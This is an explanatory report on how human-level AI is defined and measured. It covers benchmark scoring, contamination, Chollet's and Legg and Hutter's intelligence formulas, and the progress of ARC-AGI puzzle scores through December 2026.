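# Adaptability and Autonomy in Human-Level AI: What They Are and How They Are Measured

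## What human-level AI means and why high scores may not show it

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the range of mental work a person can do, rather than just play one game or answer one kind of exam question. Researchers often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they disagree about what should count. The disagreement matters more now that AI systems outscore most people on many tests. As of 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the strongest public system and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the second strongest (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The research institute Epoch AI tried these two and four others on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability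 ranking, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

A possible explanation is that rankings measure how well a system does on a defined set of tasks (task performance), but an employee needs more than this. New staff also have to learn things nobody trained them for (adaptability) and work without someone directing each step (autonomy).

### Models, agents and harnesses

A ranking compares models. A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a response piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. In training, the developer's software runs the model on an example, compares the output with a target or grades it, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. It repeats this an enormous number of times. After release, the weights normally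 stay the same, even when a user explains a new rule to the model.

The model can still follow Monday's rule as long as the rule is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. A new conversation on Tuesday won't include the rule unless other software has saved it and adds it to the window.

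An agent is a model that uses tools in repeated steps. At each step, the model produces a command, such as a search or a mouse click, and software carries it out and adds the result to the context window before the model produces its next command. The examples in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include filling out online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. The harness is the software that supplies the model's inputs, tools and memory and carries out its commands. A model can do better in one harness than in another, so a score measures the model and harness together. Artificial Analysis therefore names the harness when it reports coding results for GPT-6.2 Astra. It also gives the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses on a task.

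### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of grading them. The tester chooses a harness and settings, gives the model the tasks, and grades each output, often with a program that checks it against an answer key. In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks the model got right. Models produce text with some randomness, so the same model can pass a question once and fail it the next time, and careful testers repeat the run. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. The published score was 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but could not explain it more precisely, because testers often don't report the exact instructions and the degree of randomness they used.

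Rankings pool many such scores. For Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the institute gives each model a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits them all jointly to the data with a logistic curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. When capability is far above difficulty, scores level off near 100% and the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. Epoch fixed the capability scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, at 150. In October 2026 the top models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

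C comes only from benchmark scores, so anything that raises a model's scores on many benchmarks together will also raise C, whether or not the model has improved at anything outside those benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for certain benchmarks, and that the index then overestimates their models.

### What practice does to a score

*AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a task as a measuring instrument and an ability as a construct, which a tester has to infer from results. This inference can fail if the test-taker has trained for the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares the way developers sometimes train models for a benchmark with teaching a high school student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

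Suppose two systems each solve 80% of a set of puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden rule. One was trained on ten million puzzles of the same family, generated by its developer, while the other had only three worked examples. If the tester switches to a different family of puzzles, the heavily trained system may do far worse, because its weights fit regularities that held only in the old family. The other should do about as well as before. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, makes the general point in *ARC-AGI Series* that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data. It follows the researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Contamination is a cruder form of the same problem, in which the test questions, or close variants of them, are in the training data and the model can reproduce the answers.

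Practice is a legitimate way to improve, for people as well as AI systems, and enough varied practice may well help a system handle new things. But testers have to check whether practice explains a particular score. Epoch did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. Models have plenty of prior information about the game because it is nearly ten years old. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest setting. It won 35% on the sequel, which came out in 2026, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Mantell and Stewart take this as a sign that the scores on the original did not come solely from prior knowledge. That seems right, but the two games are similar, so much of what helps in the original presumably helps in the sequel.

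### Definitions built on work

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the new charter in April 2018 in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Besides task performance, the definition requires a high degree of self-direction, though the charter doesn't specify how long the systems must work alone or who chooses their goals.

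OpenAI has not always included that condition. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, restated the definition when the company announced a new legal structure, but wrote "automated systems", which is weaker because even a payroll program is automated. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and mentions neither autonomy nor economic value in that wording. A system that beats specialists at every separate task but needs a manager to assign the tasks and combine the results fails the charter's definition but could pass the "smarter" one.

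Adaptability does not appear in any of the three wordings. They may require it indirectly, since most jobs change and a worker who cannot learn will soon do them badly. But a developer could try to satisfy the charter by training a system on one occupation after another. ARC Prize rejects a similar economic definition on these grounds. It argues that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence.

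OpenAI's own benchmark *GDPval* shows roughly what the economic half of the charter looks like as a test. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and its designers based the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with those experts. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave agents of about the same generation three pieces of his own work and found none of the results usable. Ho thinks the gap arises because testers need to run benchmarks quickly and often, which restricts them to clean tasks with a clear end. Three tasks that one person picked and judged are weak evidence, and the models have improved a good deal since, but his explanation doesn't depend on the particular models.

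### A definition built on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on people instead of the economy, defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skills. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrow ones such as induction or associative memory.

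Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten broad abilities at 10% each. They divide each ability into narrower ones with their own shares of the score, and specify tasks for them, many adapted from tests for people. A system's score is the sum of the shares it earns, and 100% means AGI. They supply no fixed dataset or automatic grader. Anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the exam but leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Physical skills don't count. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains in the theory of human abilities that the framework omits.

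The scores below are for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. They are now dated, but they show how uneven the individual scores that make up one total can be.

| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task in Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
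| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0% | 4% |
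| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total score more than doubled between the two models, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues define this as the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience, including associations, the gist of stories and exact wording. GPT-5 scored zero on all three. The result is consistent with the models' design, since their weights stay fixed after release and their context window starts empty in each new session. Epoch AI has tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a game that takes people dozens of playthroughs to master, and its early experiments found little sign that models learned from repeated play. Frontier models have averaged above the median human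 since the release of GPT-6 Astra, but this does not necessarily mean that they improve from one game to the next.

On-the-spot reasoning is meant to cover novel problems, and it includes an item called "Adaptation". Its example is a card-sorting test in which the test-taker must work out an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt. Both models scored zero on this item, which is worth one point in a hundred. A system could score zero on both this item and long-term memory storage and still reach 89%.

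No item tests autonomy. The closest is planning, also worth one point, and its example is a 14-day itinerary for three European cities, which a model can deliver in a single reply. So a system could in principle score 100% without having worked unsupervised for an hour. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

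*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), published in November 2026, also describes AI abilities as uneven. Mollick's definition of AGI requires only that an AI be as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This leaves out dealing with other people and, as he concedes, most actual jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this definition because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

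### Adaptability and autonomy

In this report, adaptability means the ability to become competent at something new with little experience of it. A system that masters a new game after a million practice rounds has shown skill but very little adaptability.

Autonomy is acting without human direction. People use the word to mean the ability to act this way, permission to do so, or choosing one's own goals. A system can have one of these without another, and the Levels of AGI scheme from researchers at Google DeepMind grades autonomy separately from capability. The first sense, ability, best fits the charter's phrase "highly autonomous" and the complaint that models cannot yet hold down a job. Sustained autonomy means staying effective over a long stretch of work without human correction.

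A system can have either capacity without the other. A chat model shows adaptability without autonomy when a user pastes in the rules of an invented language with a few sample sentences, and the model translates a new sentence correctly but then does nothing until the user types again. The adaptation lasts only as long as the rules stay in the context window. A conventional chess program that accepts challenges on an internet server shows autonomy without adaptability. It can run for months unsupervised, but if the organizers change how the knight moves, it will keep playing by the old rule until a programmer rewrites it.

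Epoch's work tasks require adaptability, autonomy and ordinary skill, so failing a task does not show which of these the AI lacked.

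## Adaptability as efficiency in learning new skills

To find out whether a system lacks adaptability in particular, a tester has to separate how well it does a task from what it took to get that good. The best-known way to do this comes from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. ARC Prize follows this definition, which is close to what adaptability means here. Chollet treats intelligence as the process that produces skill, and thinks AI researchers have too often measured skill and assumed they were measuring intelligence.

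### Chollet's terms

Skill is how well a system does on a task, for example the share of puzzles it solves. Chollet separates the program that performs the task from the system that produced the program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a highly skilled program, but the intelligence behind it belonged to the engineers who built it.

Priors are anything helpful that a system has before it starts a task. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice, which differs from the number of examples it sees because a student who has understood a worked example gains nothing from a second copy. Scope is the set of tasks being considered. A system might learn board games efficiently and languages badly, so Chollet thinks a claim about intelligence is incomplete unless it specifies the scope.

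Generalization difficulty is the gap between what practice teaches and what the test requires. A driver who took all her lessons on dry roads faces little generalization difficulty if her test is on another dry road, but a lot if it's on ice.

Chollet also grades systems by how much novelty they can handle. A tic-tac-toe program that stores the right move for every position never has to generalize. Local generalization means handling new cases of a familiar kind, as when software trained on photos of cats and dogs labels new photos of them. Broad generalization means handling a whole family of tasks, including situations nobody foresaw. One of his examples is a household robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling tasks across many domains that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019, living things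 were the only examples Chollet knew of.

Many tests rank low on this scale even when their items are new. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses small artificial worlds built from combinations of rules and makes generalization harder by holding some rules out of training. It places three of its levels within local generalization and describes the hardest level as a small step towards broad generalization.

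For Chollet, a test situation must be new to the system's developers as well as to the system. A chess program may meet a position it has never seen, but its programmers expected this and wrote a search procedure to deal with it. Testing the program on such a position may therefore measure the programmers' foresight.

### The formula

In simplified form, each task contributes

value = w × θ × GD / (P + E)

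and the system's intelligence is the average of these values over all tasks in the scope. Here w is how much the task matters to whoever is measuring, θ is the skill the system reaches, GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. A system scores well if it reaches high skill on a task that practice did not prepare it for, using little information. The full formula also takes into account that different courses of practice could lead to the same skill, and weights each by its probability.

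The tester chooses w and observes θ. The other three terms are defined using algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

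Suppose the shortest program that reaches the required skill is 1,000 bits long. Call it the solution. Then Chollet's terms work as follows:

- P is the share of the solution that the system's starting state supplies. If someone who already had a copy of the untrained system would need only 900 more bits to write down the solution, P is 0.1.
- E adds up, over every step of practice, how many bits the new data would take off the part of the solution the system still lacks. Dividing by 1,000 turns this into a share too, though it can exceed 1, because a system that fails to absorb something will receive it as news again.
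- GD is the share of the solution that is still missing after taking into account both the starting state and the simplest program that does as well as possible in practice. (Chollet's prose describes a share "explained", but his formula gives the unexplained share, and only that reading makes a larger number mean a harder task.)

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. A tester who finds a 1,000-bit program knows the complexity is at most 1,000 bits. To show that no shorter program works, she would have to run all the shorter ones, but some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which. So the formula is mainly useful for deciding what a test should hold constant.

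### Practical substitutes and core knowledge

| Term | Rests on algorithmic complexity? | Typical substitute in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (θ) | No | Share of tasks solved |
| Weight (w) | No | Equal weights |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | Yes | Unpublished tasks, each different from the rest; how many people solve them |
| Priors (P) | Yes | Tasks that need only knowledge nearly everyone has |
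| Experience (E) | Yes | Number of examples, or of actions taken |

Chollet's paper introduced a test built this way, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Showing only a few pairs limits experience, and making each task unique is meant to keep generalization difficulty high.

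To control priors, Chollet turned to core knowledge, a theory associated with the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It holds that people are born with a few basic systems for making sense of the world, or develop them very early with little teaching. Chollet draws on four of these systems, which cover: objects, which hold together, continue to exist when hidden and affect each other by contact; agents, which pursue goals; small numbers, counting and comparison; and elementary geometry, such as symmetry, distance and whether something is inside or outside. A puzzle in which a blue block slides until it hits a wall needs only this knowledge, but one in which the colours stand for traffic lights would also need cultural knowledge. ARC Prize also excludes written English, because it would put people who don't know English and AI systems not trained on large amounts of text at a disadvantage.

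These substitutes are fairly crude. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by the share of people who solved it, but this depends on what people find hard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts how many actions a system takes compared with people, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. But one action can reveal a lot or nothing, and a system that has seen similar games before will need fewer actions because of its priors.

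Cost is a worse substitute for efficiency in Chollet's sense, because his formula counts information and leaves out money, time and electricity. A system could learn from very few examples and still be extremely expensive to run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. It presents this as support for Chollet, but it measures efficiency by comparing performance with cost.

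A larger worry is that tests may narrow the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, warns that Chollet's approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. That would be a fault in the test, because the formula averages over whatever scope of tasks the tester specifies, and a set of grid puzzles is a small scope.

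### Two systems that both reach 90%

Suppose two systems reach 90% on a new task, one after 20 examples and the other after 20,000. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 100 bits of it, so the value for priors (P) is 0.1, and generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.5 for both. These numbers are invented because no one could measure them.

The fast system gets 20 bits of relevant new information from each example and absorbs all of it. The total is 400 bits, so E is 0.4. With w set to 1, the system's value is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9.

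Most of the slow system's examples are irrelevant or already familiar, so they average only 0.2 bits each. The 20,000 examples still total 4,000 bits, four times the length of the solution, because the system keeps failing to learn from them. E is therefore 4, and the value is 0.9 × 0.5 / 4.1, or about 0.11. The slow system uses a thousand times as many examples as the other system, but its value is about one-eighth as large.

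Now suppose that the fast system had already practised a closely related task. Its starting state supplies 800 bits of the solution, so P is 0.8. The 20 examples add another 100 bits, so E is 0.1. GD also falls, to 0.1, because little of the solution is missing once the starting state is taken into account. The value is 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.1, slightly below that of the slow system.

A tester who saw only the scores and the number of examples could not distinguish the two versions of the fast system, so reports that an AI learned something "from 20 examples" mean little without information about what it had practised before.

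The choice of 90% also matters. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes that a system learns at a constant rate. Chollet's formula doesn't strictly need this assumption, as it counts all the information received on the way to a given skill level, regardless of pace. But when learning curves have different shapes, the ranking of systems can depend on the skill level chosen. A third system might reach 70% after five examples and then need 50,000 to reach 90%. It would beat the fast system if the target were 70% and lose to both of the others at 90%. A single number for learning efficiency can hide such differences, so it helps to report the whole curve.

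### Legg and Hutter's alternative

Twelve years before Chollet's paper, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed measuring how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

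where π is the agent, μ is an environment and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, so every additional bit halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has half that.

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not give them all the same weight. They gave simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, though Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits and yields 58. They argue that intelligence tests already reward this preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective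 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as grounds for the weights.

The measure gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue ranks very low because it plays chess superbly but fails everywhere else. Legg and Hutter place it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, since such a program can pick up some pattern in most environments. Fast learners also do well, because slow ones lose reward while they work out an environment. The two definitions will therefore probably agree in most ordinary comparisons.

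Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's formula rank systems differently when built-in knowledge replaces learning. For example, engineers could build a gigantic look-up table that stores a good action for every situation that can arise in the simple environments that carry nearly all the weight in Legg and Hutter's formula. Suppose the table collects 95% of the available reward there, while a second system, which starts with almost no knowledge and learns each environment as it goes, collects 80% because it loses some reward while exploring. If they do equally well in the remaining environments, Legg and Hutter's formula ranks the table higher, but Chollet's ranks the learner higher. The table contains the solutions from the start, so there is nothing to generalize. Generalization difficulty (GD) is therefore zero, and every task contributes zero to the table's score however high its skill.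 The learner starts with little prior knowledge and gets a positive score.

Like Chollet's measure, Υ is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype test that uses a sample of randomly generated programs as environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. The finite sum is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

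Another problem with K is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which computer scientists describe as the choice of a reference machine. An odd enough language could have a one-symbol command for some bizarre environment, giving that environment an enormous weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on capable agents. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the same complaint about Chollet's definition, which also uses Kolmogorov complexity.

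### Why it should matter how a system learned

An employer who needs invoices processed may not care whether the software learned from ten invoices or ten million. Legg and Hutter take this attitude to intelligence in general. The philosopher Ned Block used a machine that finds its answers in a look-up table to argue that good answers don't prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent succeeds, as long as it does so in a wide range of environments. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the more realistic case of a language model that answers every question in some field correctly but has been frozen so that it can no longer learn. The paper counts the model as intelligent in that field and treats the speed of acquiring skills as a separate dimension.

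The objection is right if the tasks are fixed and known in advance. A frozen model that processes invoices perfectly is a good purchase. But testers usually want a score to predict performance on tasks they haven't listed, and then the system's training history matters, as it did for the system trained on ten million puzzles of one family. Legg and Hutter themselves make a similar point, noting that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

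A measure that covers all computable environments doesn't need to account for how an agent learned, because there is no environment outside the test for which the agent could be unprepared. No real benchmark comes close to that coverage, so a tester has to limit, or at least record, what the system practised.

"Intelligence" may not be the right word for learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, questions whether the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but says it is hard to deny that acquiring skills efficiently is one way of being intelligent. Calling the property adaptability avoids most of this argument.

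### Why the yardstick is human

Core knowledge is what human infants start with. An octopus or a robot with radar would presumably start with something different, so a test built on human core knowledge may underrate them. Legg and Hutter mention a finding from animal research that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A visual test would therefore make rats look slower to learn than they are. Similarly, an AI that receives a coloured grid as a list of numbers may find it harder to notice a shape than a person who sees the picture.

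According to *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, Goldfeder and colleagues' *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) would still measure skill acquisition but drop human cognition as the reference point. *On the universal definition of intelligence* argues that Chollet's approach makes a trade-off, gaining precision by becoming human-centred.

Chollet accepts that the standard of comparison is human and argues that some such choice is unavoidable. The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, so a measure has to favour some problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized too, and it covers the problems people care about. ARC Prize adds that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence.

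Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by favouring simple environments, but Leike and Hutter's result suggests that this still requires an arbitrary choice, now of the reference machine. Critics who object to human priors on intuition therefore have no obvious neutral alternative to offer. Human priors are a reasonable choice for testing whether AI matches people, because they give both sides roughly the same starting knowledge. They would be a poor basis for comparing two systems that design proteins.

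### Whether pretraining counts as evolution

Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. If all of this text counts as experience, they look like very inefficient learners. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that people acquire language from far less. But evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a model usually begins with random weights. Perhaps pretraining is comparable to evolution, and a model's experience begins only when a user shows it a new task. By that count, a model that infers a rule from three examples learns about as efficiently as a person who does the same.

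Some experiments support the idea that an inherited starting point speeds up learning. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) combined simulated natural selection with ordinary training. Networks that had gone through selection but not training performed about as well as unselected ones, but the results suggested that selection had prepared them to learn quickly. *Model Connectomes* (Kotar and Tuckute, 2025) gave a language model an inherited pattern of connections and then trained it on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), chosen to resemble the amount a growing child encounters. The model did as well as or better than two closely matched models on language tasks.

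Other attempts have been less successful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* examines training models on artificial data first, to give them useful priors for language. Mixing such data evenly throughout training instead produced no significant improvement in how well the models predicted natural text.

One weakness of the comparison with evolution, which Chollet notes in a footnote, is that a genome can't hold much information. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same point with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in October 2025, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Patel argued that evolution has to fit everything into 3 gigabytes of DNA, so it is closer to finding an algorithm for learning during life than to pretraining. (At two bits per letter, the three billion letters of the human genome would fit into less than one gigabyte, which strengthens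 his argument.) Karpathy agreed that DNA includes learning algorithms, but he thinks that AI developers are running a different process from evolution. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy describes models as "ghosts" that come from imitating people and their data, whereas animals come from evolution.

Despite its small size, a genome could still supply a great deal of useful structure. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) trained networks whose connections had to be generated from a much more compressed code, and these networks performed as well as networks trained directly.

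Chollet's formula helps here because it adds priors and experience. Moving pretraining from experience (E) to priors (P) leaves it in the denominator, and may also reduce generalisation difficulty (GD), as it did for the system that had practised a related task. People's priors count in the denominator too. *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, an online forum post, quotes Chollet describing intelligence as adapting to situations that neither evolutionary history nor past experience prepared you for, which treats innate and learned preparation alike.

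P counts the pieces of a task's solution that a system already has. A general ability to learn contains few of these, so it incurs almost no penalty in the formula, whether it came from evolution or from pretraining. Knowledge that overlaps with the solution incurs a large penalty in either case. The dispute then becomes how much of the answer pretraining supplied for each task. It may be nearly all of the answer for a law exam and very little for a puzzle with newly invented rules. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, so testers usually can't work out the share and have to write tasks that the data are unlikely to cover.

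## Transfer to problems unlike those met in training

Transfer means using what was learned in one setting to succeed in a different one, so a task that the training data don't cover tests a system's ability to transfer. In near transfer, the two settings share most of their structure. A cashier who moves to a shop with a different till mostly has to find the new buttons for things she already knows how to do. In far transfer, the settings look quite different, and the learner has to notice that an old idea applies. A traffic engineer might realize that the mathematics of traffic jams also explains why patients pile up in an emergency department. Near and far transfer have no sharp line between them, so a claim that a system "can transfer" means little without a description of what changed between training and test.

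Testers often call a problem new without specifying to whom. As in Chollet's chess example, it may be new to the system but not to its developers. If a teacher writes a word problem about two trains this morning, the developers have probably already prepared the system for similar questions. A problem is new in kind only if it requires a method, or a combination of methods, that the system has never practised, and the usual method still solves this one. A correct answer is therefore evidence of near transfer at most.

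### How testers control for contamination

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial language model can be sure that a problem is new to it. The training data include much of the public internet, and even a complete list of them wouldn't be enough to check, because the same problem could appear with different names and numbers, or in a forum thread that explains the solution. Developers also train models on synthetic data, generated by a program or another model, so a model may have been trained on close variants of a question that never appeared online. Experimenters can rule this out by creating all the training data themselves, as *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* did with its artificial worlds, but testers of commercial models have only partial controls.

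One way to keep test problems unlike those met in training is to keep them secret. ARC Prize (2025) divides its second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, into 1,000 public puzzles for training and three evaluation sets of 120. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. The semi-private set is not published online, but testers send its puzzles to AI companies' servers whenever they test a commercial model. Testers use the private set only for contest entries that run offline.

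Keeping test questions secret stops a system from looking up or memorizing the answers, but the scores can still leak information. If a team changes its program and its score rises, the team has learned a little about the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues estimate that contests between 2020 and 2024 disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles. For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize moved the live leaderboard to the semi-private set and gave each team its private score only once, after the contest closed. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a hidden question from closely resembling many public ones.

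Other testers write new questions after a model's training has ended. The model can't have memorized these questions, but they may well resemble ones it trained on. Once the questions circulate and a later model trains on them, that model could have memorized them.

Testers can alter a well-known question to check whether a model is relying on a memorised answer. In an old riddle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river without leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. His boat holds only one of them at a time, so he needs seven crossings. If the tester changes the boat to hold all three, he needs only one. A model that still describes seven crossings is probably reproducing the familiar answer. A correct answer shows that the model has at least taken the change into account, though it may have been trained on altered riddles too. Testers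 also have to check that the change didn't make the question harder or ambiguous, since either could lower the score for reasons unrelated to memory.

### The ARC puzzles and the people who solved them

ARC-AGI-1 is the current name for the puzzles in Chollet's 2019 paper, and ARC-AGI-2 keeps their format. The solver typically sees two to five example pairs of input and output grids, then a new input grid for which it must produce the whole output grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts because some puzzles are ambiguous.

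Many of the older puzzles have a single rule, such as "objects fall down", but the newer ones tend to combine rules. In one that Chollet and colleagues describe, the input contains coloured objects and a framed rectangle with holes in it. The output shows only the framed area, with each hole filled in the colour of the object that has the same shape. To get the grid right, a solver has to crop it to the frame, rescale the objects to match them to the holes, and fill each hole with the right colour.

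Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. Neither occupation nor experience with programming or mathematics clearly predicted how well someone did, which suggests that the puzzles don't depend on specialist knowledge.

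Because of this selection, the common claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true only of the group. At the launch in March 2025, ARC Prize reported an average score of 60% for its human panel. In the later technical report, 66% of attempts at individual test grids succeeded. A system that scores 85% therefore does considerably better than a typical participant, even though it fails puzzles that some people can solve.

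### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen's offline system, Fields Model, had reached 91.25% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that four teams had passed 85%, the contest's target. The table shows the progress towards that result, with the earlier scores from Chollet and colleagues and *ARC Prize 2025*.

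| Date | System | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | ARC-AGI-1, private | 20% |
| Early 2024 | Best system so far | ARC-AGI-1 | About 34% |
| Late 2024 | The ARChitects, winners of ARC Prize 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 76–88% |
| May 2025 | Released version of o3, medium effort | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 3% |
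| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of ARC Prize 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

Comparing scores on the first and second sets gives a rough test of transfer. The two sets share a format and rely on the same core knowledge, and the human average fell only slightly, from 64.2% to 60%. On the semi-private sets, however, the released o3 fell from 53% to 3% and the ARChitects' system from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, so what these systems had learned on the first set helped them hardly at all on the second.

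The experiment isn't clean, because ARC Prize had removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and written new ones to exploit the weaknesses of AI reasoning systems, so some fall was to be expected. Still, it is striking that the puzzles could become so much harder for machines while staying about as hard for people.

### What produced the gains

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed near 34%. The later gains came from systems that do extra work on each puzzle, by searching for a program, training on the puzzle itself or reasoning at length.

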